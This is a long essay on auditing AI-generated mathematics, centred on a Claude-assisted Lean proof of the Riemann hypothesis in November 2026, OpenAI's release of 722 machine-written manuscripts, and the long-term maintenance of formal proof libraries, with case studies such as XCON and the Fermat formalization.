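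The rewrite made the result easier to improve. The digested proof gives an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but its second lemma is stated more generally than needed, to help readers who wanted to modify the method. By 27 May, Senger (2026) had reported in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that Sawin had reached an exponent of 1.014114.

### The 722 manuscripts

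In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers, most of them by an unreleased model, on 372 open problems, according to the mathematician Melissa Lee in Information Age (2026). (Nikolaou counts 721 manuscripts.) Within days, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of an elementary error and amended several others whose mistakes invalidated their results. It claimed to have formalized about 300 of the main results.

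A senior colleague of Lee's tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and told her it was so unintelligible that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". This is one reader's opinion of one paper, and nobody has published a count of how many are unreadable. Vedomosti's *FT*, a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that experts found impressive work in the release as well as errors and unreadable texts. Nikolaou notes that the manuscripts are labeled in the repository as raw research data that may contain errors, so OpenAI wasn't presenting them as finished expositions.

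OpenAI said it had consulted the independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research institute in Princeton, and had drawn on the group's advice and public recommendations in deciding how to release the results. OpenAI didn't specify in the announcement which recommendations it followed, so the announcement is not evidence that the group approved of the manuscripts or the release.

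The two cases differ mostly in how much expert attention each result received. Giving each of 372 problems nine authors would mean filling more than 3,000 author slots. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, believes the same experts would have found the counterexample themselves if they had spent a similar amount of time looking for one. The comparison isn't controlled, since the unit distance problem was unusually famous and its proof unusually short. But it suggests that even if a model had written good expositions, most of the October results would still have lacked a reader.

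### Does anyone need to understand the proof?

Macbeth recalls that in 2023 Alex Kontorovich described a nightmare in which AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in a million incomprehensible lines and mathematicians spend the rest of their lives trying to work out what the proof means. The proof of November 2026 has about 17 million lines. Mathematicians disagree about how bad this is.

Jordan Ellenberg argued at a National Academies workshop that mathematics exists mainly to deepen human understanding, and that formalization should serve this aim. Vedomosti reports that Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London also considers it important to know why a result is true, but sees the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as largely a triumph for human mathematics because it builds on structures that people created.

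In September 2026, Fields Medal winners said that AI companies' pursuit of mathematical problems was harming mathematics. They argued that ideas from AI don't fully become part of mathematics unless mathematicians develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject, and that the companies' releases could disrupt how mathematicians pass on knowledge. In June, a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and historians had already proposed rules for using AI, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*.

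Others are glad to have the answers. Marcus du Sautoy said AI helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that without it he would probably have died not knowing. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial told Live Science that mathematics already has papers with 20 authors who each understand only one part, and that this is fine.

Buzzard's example of his 20-author paper supports less than it may seem to, because every part of that paper has somebody who understands it and can answer questions or repair a mistake. A machine-made proof may have parts that nobody understands, so a better comparison would be a paper whose authors had all died before anyone else read it.

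In October, Caraiani's postdoctoral researcher Dongryul Kim found that one of OpenAI's proofs bore directly on his work. It made his research simpler, and he thinks it's good that the problem is solved. But the proof gave no comprehensible reason why the result holds, and he doesn't know whether anyone understands it yet. He could cite the theorem after an audit, but he would need the missing explanation to adapt the proof's method to a new problem.

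So mathematicians can rely on a theorem without understanding its proof, but they need that understanding for most of what they do next. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, asks whether an AI-generated proof has taught people something new about the problem. He gives the unit distance result a "moderated yes" because it showed that number theory has more to offer geometry than people suspected, though it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

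Lee asks who should make sense of arguments that people can't follow at first. This question matters especially to early-career researchers, who don't yet know how others will value their work when a model's result may be published before theirs. OpenAI's researchers and the nine outside mathematicians improved the unit distance proof before it came out. With many of the October papers, readers had to do that work themselves.

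## One audit from start to finish: the Riemann Hypothesis proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a four-page note and 14 compressed archives of Lean code. The archives held a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found in about six weeks with an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese news summary, reports that the proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Alpöge published no paper with it, so anyone checking the result had to start from the code.

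### What the hypothesis claims

The zeta function is defined by the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which is finite when s is a complex number with real part greater than 1. It can be extended in exactly one way to a differentiable function on all complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. It also has infinitely many other zeros, and the hypothesis is that they all have real part 1/2. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions a database of more than 103 billion of these nontrivial zeros. All of them have real part 1/2, but no finite list can prove the hypothesis.

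The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and a standard formula predicts about 78,628, which is 130 too many. The hypothesis is true exactly when this error grows hardly any faster than the square root of the number we count up to (1,000 for a million).

### Reading the statement

The target already existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis in a paper that came out 16 months before the proof. Slightly reformatted, the statement is:

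```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The formal statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The condition `s ≠ 1` excludes the one point where the zeta function is undefined and Mathlib assigns a default value.

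The audit surface also includes the definition of `riemannZeta`, which is technical and doesn't look much like the sum. An auditor doesn't have to read it, because Mathlib contains proofs that `riemannZeta` equals the sum when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Away from 1, only one function has both properties. Loeffler and Stoll also used their definitions of zeta and related functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, and a bad definition would probably have hindered that proof.

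Someone still had to confirm that Alpöge's library proves this statement and not a similar one with the same name. Two independent tools did so, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician who published a log of his checks, also used the comparison feature of a checker called con-leche to confirm that the library proves five specified theorems.

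Those five include versions of the *generalized* Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the proof covers the family named after Dirichlet, but not all the functions mathematicians expect the hypothesis to hold for. The Lean and Mathlib organizations certified only the classical hypothesis, so anyone who wants to cite the generalized one has to read that statement too.

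Sutherland also tested whether the proof could be used to prove other statements equivalent to the hypothesis, Head Topics reports. Such a test is useful because some equivalents need much simpler definitions. An auditor could, for instance, derive the version that Jeffrey Lagarias published in 2002. It says that for every whole number n ≥ 1, the divisors of n add up to at most

```
H + e^H · ln(H),   where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n
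```

The Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, for every positive integer n, the divisors of n add up to at most Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) ln(Hₙ), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. For example, the divisors of 12 add up to 28, and the limit is about 28.3. A reader who knows nothing about complex numbers can understand this statement, and a Lean proof of it from `RiemannHypothesis` would be good evidence that Mathlib's definition isn't too weak.

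### Checking the steps

On 12 November, eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any proof that someone calls verified in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists them as whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. The joint statement that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed on 21 November covers nearly the same four points, according to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*.

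In July, Lean's kernel had accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. A week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035, according to a reaction quoted in the newsletter thezvi. At first sight, another fault in Lean would have been a more ordinary explanation than a real proof.

The checkers worked from an exported data file. Sutherland rebuilt the library on an isolated machine without a network connection, and ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the resulting proof file matched the original in every one of its more than 61.5 billion bytes. Dozens of other people compiled the code too. These are the results for the individual checkers:

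| Checker | Result | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Accepted each of the 175,187 files | Two further runs were still going on 22 November |
| nanoda | Accepted the whole export | 27 minutes 42 seconds; 80 threads |
| con-leche | Accepted the whole export | 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| Lean4Lean | Accepted each of the 175,187 files | Five files first hit a limit on computation steps and passed once Sutherland raised it |
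| con-ron | Accepted the proof, according to the joint statement | No published time found in press reports |

The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The comparison with Mathlib's statement also rules out an unproved conjecture among the hypotheses, which an axiom list would not show. Mathlib is the library's only direct dependency, so any theorem the argument needs from the literature must be proved either in the library itself or in Mathlib.

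The joint statement makes an unusual claim, reported by Mint (2026), that con-leche and con-ron have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. ENTER.CO credits nanoda and con-leche with this guarantee, probably by mistake, since nanoda had soundness errors of its own in the summer. The joint statement offers the guarantee as an answer to worries about flaws in Lean's logic. But if the guarantee covers the full logic, it must rest on an extra assumption, as a consistency proof inside Lean would. People then have to trust that assumption and the program that checked the soundness proofs. The guarantee is still useful because it rules out the ordinary programming errors that made up most of the summer's trouble.

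Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland told Scientific American that the probability of something being wrong was approximately zero. His confidence seems justified, because a false proof would have had to pass several separately written checkers, whose developers had just spent months looking for errors, and the statement had been public for over a year.

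Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* predicted that checking the statement and looking for gaps would probably take weeks. It took a day because people had already done most of the work when they wrote the definition, the comparison tools and the checkers.

### What Alpöge understood

In his note, Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He said in a footnote that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He warned that his description of them, which came from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense", but said the Lean code should settle any doubt. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) identifies one of the areas he hadn't mastered as higher-rank automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions.

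The starting point is easier to explain. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a new proof of a similar statement in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. His method limits how many solutions an equation can have:

1. Construct a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere but has a repeated zero at every solution of the equation.
2. Count each zero as many times as it repeats. The total can't exceed the polynomial's degree.
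3. Divide. If the degree is 100 and every solution is a zero repeated ten times, there are at most ten solutions.

Stepanov used derivatives to show that a zero is repeated, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge's substitute is a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one automorphic form into another. Each link in the chain imitates one repetition of a zero. Claude suggested using a chain with √X links to count the primes up to X, suitably weighted, so counting those up to a million takes 1,000 links. Alpöge said this suggestion was the line that would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

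Rubinstein has since described the argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarizes one of the argument's central ideas, which is to construct objects that must be highly divisible and then show that they can't be very large. In a simple case, a whole number divisible by 1,000 and strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 has to be 0. In the proof, the conflict between divisibility and size leads to estimates with the exponent 1/2, which is the square root in the statement about primes.

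### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge wrote in his note that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, and many news reports repeated the figure. On 23 November he said that it was a joke and apologized. He also acknowledged that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material. The page count is therefore not a real measure of the proof's length, but anyone can download the archives and count the lines.

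On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, again written with Claude. One was meant to be readable and the other compact. Techno-Science (2026) gives their lengths without comments and blank lines, and Head Topics' *Riemann hypothesis* gives them with both included. The ratios compare each figure with the original 17,374,215 lines:

| Version | Without comments and blank lines | Original is longer by | With comments and blank lines | Original is longer by |
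|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | about 300,000 | 58 times | about 477,000 | 36 times |
| Compact | about 76,000 | 229 times | about 113,000 | 154 times |

The often-quoted 99.6 percent reduction is based on the figure of 76,000. If the original total includes comments and blank lines, as such totals usually do, the fairer ratios are 36 and 154.

Both versions prove the same five main theorems. Rubinstein announced on 26 November that he had finished checking the compact one, and Sutherland's checks also succeeded. The people who shortened the proof work for the company that produced it, but this doesn't affect the proof's validity because outsiders ran the checkers. Claude also wrote the explanations that accompany the code, but no checker can test those.

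Someone who read one line a minute for 40 hours a week would need about 139 years to read the original and about seven months to read the compact version without its comments. A small team could divide up the compact version. But compact Lean can be hard to follow, and most people who want to learn the argument would do better with the version that is four times as long.

It also suggests that the original length had little to do with the difficulty of the mathematics. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) notes that Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 14 million lines, although people have understood its proof since the 1990s. Claude seems to produce millions of lines for a large project whether or not the argument is new. For the Riemann Hypothesis, at least, most of the original length was unnecessary, and even the compact version may not be the shortest possible.

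### The expositions so far

People started writing explanations before the shorter versions came out. By early December there were at least four:

| Exposition | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Rubinstein | 265 pages in the version of 22 November | Incomplete: several intermediate results still lack a readable proof |
| The rh-lean-roadmap project | 1,687 pages | No complete independent review by people |
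| Bartosz Naskręcki | 1,155 pages | No complete independent review by people |
| Olga Holtz | 6 pages, reportedly from 2 December | A summary of the central argument |

Rubinstein wrote his exposition with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, and AI also did much of the work on the two longest ones. Those two follow the argument step by step and link it to the Lean proof, so a reader who doubts a passage can look up the corresponding code. The prose can still differ from the code, as it did in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, and nobody has reported comparing all of either exposition with the code in detail.

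MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, drew on Alpöge's proof, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide for her six-page note. The article also treats the 250,000 pages as real, so its account of her note needs confirmation. Six pages can't contain a complete proof of this kind unless they cite nearly all the difficult parts, but the note could still be the most useful of the four documents for a mathematician deciding whether to spend months on the others.

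Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expected that mathematicians working together could get a readable proof below 10,000 pages, and perhaps below 1,000, according to Head Topics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. The two long expositions are already close to 1,000 pages. Number theorists could settle whether they are readable by trying to reconstruct the main steps from them.

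### Recognition and the prize

Mathematicians quickly accepted that the hypothesis is true. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understood it yet. In Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich said that he normally reads a paper, decides whether he believes every line, and ends up with a deep understanding of why the result is true. This time, he said, the computer had checked the proof, but he still had to work to understand it.

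The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the solution, wrote its rules for that older process. They require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. If a journal published a full account in early 2027, the earliest possible award would be in early 2029. The institute's board can accept a less conventional form of publication if its scientific advisers recommend one. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute hadn't decided whether to award Alpöge the prize.

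On 22 November the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved. By early December the institute had moved it to a category called "Active problems". The Head Topics headline *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* says that the institute has recognized the solution, but the article describes only the change of category and the review that could follow. No journal had published a complete readable account by then.

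The delay is sensible if the institute wants to reward a contribution to mathematics that people can use, but two more years of waiting would add very little evidence about whether the theorem is true. Alessandro Maria Masullo's separate attempt is a 940-page manuscript, written without AI according to IBTimes Australia, and he says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. Proof checkers could settle the status of Alpöge's 17 million lines in a day, while experts will need to go through Masullo's much shorter text unless somebody formalizes it.

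### How typical the case is

This audit had unusual advantages. The hypothesis is so famous that dozens of people spent their weekend checking the proof, and mathematicians at several universities began explaining it immediately. The statement is a few lines long and uses no definitions of Alpöge's own. OpenAI's ten-proofs release, by comparison, had 218 local definitions and few readers. The same checkers could process a proof about an obscure object just as fast, but someone would first have to establish that it is the intended object.

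This one case is enough to show that an enormous proof need not have an enormous audit surface. We can't infer from it how often such a proof shrinks by a factor of 150, since nobody has reported a similar effort on many other proofs of this size. It is also little evidence of how long understanding takes. The available expositions are only days or weeks old, and they were written with AI help that earlier generations of mathematicians lacked, so the decades spent on the four-color theorem aren't a good guide.

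A follow-up result is already harder to audit. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to the zeta functions of certain number fields. An independent check the next day confirmed that the Lean code compiles and relies on exactly three declared external axioms. Each is meant to state a published theorem that Axiom Math cited instead of proving in Lean. Before anyone can rely on the extension, a specialist has to compare the three axioms with the published theorems, including every condition on the number fields. A missing condition could make an axiom false, and the checkers would still accept the proof.

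## Keeping formal reasoning readable over years

The checkers that accepted the Riemann hypothesis proof in November 2026 ran on files written for particular versions of Lean and Mathlib. Someone who tries to build those files with 2036 software will almost certainly get errors, even though the mathematics hasn't changed. Over ten years, library authors rename lemmas, generalize definitions and delete old code. Lean's developers improve its tactics, which breaks scripts that relied on the old behavior. File formats change, and so do the operating systems that old programs need.

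A proof can also keep passing, with no error message to alert people, while its statement changes meaning, because the statement depends on definitions that may be in someone else's library. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, imagines a library where `IsPrime` means "prime and greater than 3". If maintainers narrowed an ordinary definition of primes in this way, many theorems that begin "if p is prime" would still pass but no longer apply to 2 or 3.

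The only person who knows why a definition has an odd extra condition may change fields, and if a machine wrote the proof, there may never have been such a person.

### Frozen copies and living developments

People can preserve a frozen copy of a proof, which lets anyone rerun the original check, or they can keep a living development, which changes along with its tools so that others can build on it. Freezing a Lean proof takes five steps:

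1. Save the source code, the exact version of Lean, and the exact version of every library the proof uses. Lean projects list these versions in two small files, but the libraries themselves are usually on the internet and may disappear, so save them too.
2. Save an image of the whole software environment in which the build succeeded.
3. Save the exported derivation.
4. Save the audited statement and its definitions, in Lean and in ordinary language, with the names and versions of the checkers.
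5. Every few years, run the export through the checkers of the day.

Storing and rechecking an exported proof takes little space or time. Even the export of the Riemann hypothesis proof fits on an ordinary memory card, and a large machine can recheck it in under half an hour.

Freezing a formal proof together with its software also preserves the software's faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with Lean's check marks beside it. The bug behind it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Anyone who reruns a frozen project with one of those versions gets the same result as before, whether or not it was right.

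The export matters most in the long run. In the 1970s, L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated a whole textbook, Edmund Landau's construction of the number systems, into de Bruijn's language Automath. In 2002 Freek Wiedijk described an Automath checker, written from scratch, that could check the old text. One person could do this because the language is simple. Someone reviving a Lean project from its source would have to rebuild Lean's tactics as well as a checker, but with the export they would need only the checker.

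A frozen proof is awkward to build on because any new project that imports it has to use the same old versions of its dependencies. Maintaining the proof means regularly updating it to new versions of Lean and Mathlib, repairing what breaks, checking that the audited statements still mean the same thing, and telling users what changed. This work is ongoing, and the amount depends on how much the proof relies on code that other people are changing.

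### What upkeep has cost

Mathlib has already been moved in full to a new language once. Lean 4 can't read Lean 3 files, so the community had to port about a million lines. A program called mathport produced a rough translation, which volunteers corrected file by file. They finished in July 2023, after less than a year of concentrated work. Mathlib had about 1.5 million lines by November 2024. By September 2026 it had at most about 2.6 million, judging by Anthropic's description of a 13-million-line proof as more than five times as long as Mathlib.

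Routine upkeep takes paid staff, though it is less visible than a migration. In its first year, which began in July 2023, Lean FRO hired 11 people and merged 1,545 changes into Lean, about 30 a week. Some of those changes made Mathlib slower, and the organization also reported a backlog of technical debt (old shortcuts that make later changes harder). To give users time to adapt when a lemma is renamed, Mathlib's maintainers usually keep the old name working for some months, with a warning that gives the new one.

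Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs opened in 2004 and by 2024 held around 800 entries and roughly four million lines. When Isabelle's developers change the system, they rebuild the archive and help repair the entries that break, so an entry can survive after its author has lost interest. The developers know best what they changed, which helps them make the repairs, and they see how much a change breaks before they release it. Each Isabelle release also has a matching frozen copy of the archive, which stays available for download.

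Proofs about software have to follow the software as well. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the central program that controls what other programs on a computer may do (it has nothing to do with a proof assistant's kernel). In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported an Isabelle proof that its C code meets its specification. The code had about 8,700 lines and the proof about 200,000, and the proof took around 20 person-years, including the tools and libraries the team had to build. They also described what it cost to update the proof after changing the code:

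| Change to seL4 | Design and code | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| A new system call that combines a few existing ones | 1 day | Less than a person-week |
| A large feature that interacts with much of the kernel | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |

The difference comes mostly from invariants, which are properties that must hold after every operation. Most of the proof still works after a change that preserves them all, but if the change alters one, somebody has to revisit every operation that relied on it. Since 2009 the team has added features and support for more types of processor, and the proofs have grown past a million lines. The developers rerun them automatically when the code changes, so they find out straight away if a proof breaks.

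All three cases show that experts can keep large formal developments working for decades. But in each case people cared enough to do it, and for Lean and seL4 somebody paid for much of the work, so they are much weaker evidence about a proof that nobody has adopted.

### Repairing a proof after a definition changes

Proof repair means changing a formal proof so that it checks again after its definitions, library or tools have changed. Suppose the maintainers of a small library decide to define evenness as Mathlib does, without multiplication:

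```
def IsEven (n : Nat) := ∃ c, n = 2 * c     -- before
def IsEven (n : Nat) := ∃ c, n = c + c     -- after
```

The short proof that the sum of two even numbers is even now fails. It ends with `rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]`, and Lean reports that it can't find anything of the form x(y + z) to rewrite. A careful repair goes like this:

1. Keep the old definition under another name, such as `OldEven`.
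2. Prove that `IsEven n` holds exactly when `OldEven n` does. Here that takes a line or two. If nobody can prove it, the meaning may have changed, and a person has to audit the affected statements again.
3. Rebuild the library and list the proofs that fail.
4. Repair each one. In the even-number proof, the remaining goal is k + k + (m + m) = k + m + (k + m), so it's enough to replace `Nat.mul_add` with `Nat.add_add_add_comm`, the lemma for swapping the middle two of four added numbers. For a longer proof, it may be easier to convert the hypotheses to `OldEven`, run the old proof and convert the conclusion back.
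5. Rebuild everything, and check that no `sorry` or extra axiom has slipped in during the repairs.
6. Delete `OldEven` once other projects have stopped using it.

The second step comes before the rebuild because a rebuild can miss the worst changes. Changing the 2 in the original definition to a 3 doesn't break this proof, but it would make the attempt to prove the two definitions equivalent fail immediately.

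The version of the proof that calls `omega` needs no repair because both definitions are linear arithmetic. Powerful tactics can make a proof last longer, but the proof depends on those tactics continuing to work as they do now.

Talia Ringer and colleagues automated the use of such equivalences for Rocq in *Proof Repair Across Type Equivalences* (2021). Their tool takes a proven correspondence between an old type and a new one and rewrites functions and proofs to use the new type. In one case study, it converted proofs about unary numbers, where 3 is "the successor of the successor of the successor of 0", into proofs about binary ones. The tool can't help when the old and new definitions mean different things.

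Language models can attempt repairs without a correspondence. *Baldur* (2023), by Emily First and colleagues, describes a model that tries to prove a theorem in Isabelle and, if it fails, tries again using the failed proof and the error message. The second try let it prove somewhat more theorems. But the model was fixing proofs it had just written, which is a different task from updating a ten-year-old library.

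### XCON

Rule bases can age much faster than proof libraries because they describe things that keep changing. XCON, originally called R1, configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. Its creator, John McDermott, wrote in *The Formative Years* that a typical VAX-11 computer had about 90 components. The program worked out what a customer's order was missing, made substitutions, and drew diagrams of how the parts fitted together. Digital's factories began using it regularly in January 1980.

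XCON began with fewer than 800 rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that it had grown to 6,200 over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. That's roughly 60 rules a week. If the changes had been random, only about an eighth of the rules an auditor had read would have been unchanged three years later. In practice, the changes probably clustered around new products, so more of the old rules would have stayed the same.

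Other papers give figures consistent with these but don't independently confirm them. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites Digital's estimate that 40 to 50 percent of the product knowledge changed each year, and mentions counts of up to 6,000 rules. Its source for the rate of change is Bachant, who also coauthored the 1987 paper. Some popular accounts give XCON only 2,500 rules, which is presumably an earlier count.

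XCON still configured computers satisfactorily in 1987, but it was getting harder to change. In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) write that a major reason was that a rule's purpose usually wasn't clear from the rule itself. A hypothetical rule might put a disk controller in the third slot when the second is full. Its author may have wanted to limit the electrical load, save space or keep a cable short. A maintainer who doesn't know the reason can't tell whether the rule should apply to next year's cabinet.

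The order of the rules caused similar trouble. When several rules apply at once, a program of this type chooses between them by general conventions, such as preferring the rule with the more specific conditions. An author could add a condition just to make a rule run earlier. Another maintainer might later delete that condition because it looked redundant, and change the program's behavior in a case that seemed unrelated. The reasons behind MYCIN's rules were similarly hard to see, but MYCIN didn't need half its rules revised every year.

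Digital responded with RIME, a new rule language and a method for organizing rules, and began rewriting XCON in it. RIME was meant to make the structure of the task and the role of each rule explicit. Wright and colleagues add that Digital's product knowledge had become too complex for any one person to maintain, so the developers divided the rules into modules and let maintainers specialize. This is sensible, but there is little evidence of how well it worked. Soloway and colleagues assessed the new version while Digital was still writing it, so they could judge its potential to be easier to maintain but not how much work it eventually saved.

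Yen and colleagues proposed separating what a rule does from how the program does it. In their example, a rule specifies only that the program should display the car's status when the driver's door is open. Separate pieces of code, called methods, check for problems such as low tire pressure or low brake fluid. Each operation, such as displaying the status, also includes instructions for choosing among its methods, so their order no longer depends on how someone wrote the conditions. A programmer can add a new warning without changing the rule about the door.

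At AT&T, Wright and colleagues built PROSE, a configurer for telephone equipment, and wrote its product facts in a simple language, separate from the rest of the program. One fact concerns a shelf with seven slots: if m of them hold monitoring packs, at most 7 − m can hold packs of another type. Product experts could read these facts with a little help and took part in code inspections. The system also flagged many contradictions automatically. The team reported that maintenance was straightforward, even though some AT&T products changed nearly as fast as Digital's. The language had no general "or" and no way to say "not", which helped keep the automatic checks fast. This worked for telephone equipment, but a hospital's policies would be hard to write without either word. The report was also written by the people who built the system, and it doesn't compare PROSE's maintenance costs with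 XCON's.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

Between 7 and 17 August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Calabi-Yau at 50* gives its length as 14 million lines, the figure used earlier, but Anthropic says 13 million, as does DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the Prove2Me platform. The agents proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,500 of them.

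The agents themselves had trouble keeping track of a large development. In the early attempts they soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved the project to Prove2Me, which kept three things that a future maintainer would also want:

- a graph of which statements depend on which
- separate files for statements and proofs, so that someone can replace a proof without touching the results that use it
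- a description of each statement in ordinary language, which agents could search to find results to reuse

The Fermat formalization is better organized than its length suggests. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives the address of the public code, but the announcement doesn't name anyone who will keep that code working with new versions of Lean.

Kevin Buzzard told Anthropic that machine-made formalizations "are now robust enough to be built upon", and noted that this one has many layers. That is good evidence that agents can build on each other's work within a couple of weeks, using the same version of Lean, but not that people will be able to build on it in five years. Buzzard is well placed to judge it because he has a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He says Claude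 took a somewhat different route through the literature from his team's, so his team still has work to do.

Mathlib couldn't take in the Fermat proof in its current form. Between November 2024 and September 2026, the library grew by at most about 50,000 lines a month. At that rate, adding the proof's 13 million lines would take more than 20 years, even if the maintainers accepted nothing else. If the proof shrank by a factor of 36, as the Riemann hypothesis proof did in its readable version, it would have about 360,000 lines, which would take roughly seven months to add. Reviewers would still have to decide whether the definitions were the ones they wanted. Albert Jiang, who works on open-source AI models for mathematics, notes that AI has already led people to dispute whether Mathlib is maintainable.

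Upkeep matters mainly to people who want to use the algebra, geometry and number theory inside the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone who only wants to cite the theorem can rely on a frozen copy for as long as somebody rechecks it, since a comparator has confirmed that the statement matches the one in Mathlib.

### The orphaned sphere-packing proof

In early 2026 the company Math Inc produced about 200,000 lines of Lean that formalize Maryna Viazovska's results on the densest packing of equal balls in 8 and 24 dimensions. Other people had been working on the same formalization for years. The mathematician David Bessis reports in *The fall of the theorem economy* that Math Inc joined that effort, used its insights, went silent and then announced that it had finished. Many in the Mathlib community were angry.

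Bessis says the result is now "an orphaned 200,000-line blob". A one-off formalization becomes useful to others only after somebody makes it general, coherent and compatible with the rest of the library, a process Alex Kontorovich calls canonization. This often means changing the definitions and sometimes the theorem. Users of ordinary software complain when the design is bad, but a proof library may go years without a new user, and nobody notices the bad design until one arrives. Mathematicians also give most of the credit to whoever finishes first, which leaves little reward for anyone who cleans up afterward.

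He therefore expects formal mathematics to split into Mathlib, which people can understand, and "Mathslop", a mass of results that are known to be correct but that nobody has understood. Patrick Massot, a mathematician who works on formalization, is even more pessimistic. In a comment that Bessis quotes, he predicts that AI companies will turn the area into a wasteland and advises young people to pick less glamorous projects.

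Bessis is right that credit for finishing first can discourage others from tidying the proof, but it doesn't always. In the same essay he imagined an AI lab announcing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, though he didn't expect that exact scenario. The real proof was more than eight times as long, and several mathematicians began explaining it within days, even though Alpöge and Claude already had the credit. The result was famous enough to attract them anyway, but most of the 29,500 theorems in the Fermat proof won't attract people to explain them.

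Models might be able to do this upkeep themselves. Bessis accepts that future systems will probably surpass people at canonization too, but in the spring of 2026 he judged that models at the time could barely do it. His judgment now looks too pessimistic about one part of the job, given how quickly Claude helped shorten the Riemann hypothesis proof.

The statements stayed fixed there, so Lean could reject any version that no longer proved them. Repairing proofs after an update is the same kind of work, so it suits models well. In the worst case, agents could prove everything again from scratch. Proving Fermat's Last Theorem from scratch took 11 days and about six billion tokens of model output. That is a lot, but it gives a rough upper limit on the time and tokens a repair would need if newer models are at least as good.

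Choosing definitions for a shared library is harder to hand over to AI models. Lean will accept a clumsy definition of a modular form, and the problem may show only when someone tries to use it in another field. Models can draft definitions and test them on known cases, but there is little evidence yet about how often experienced maintainers would accept their definitions.

### Versioning and the Moonshine conjecture

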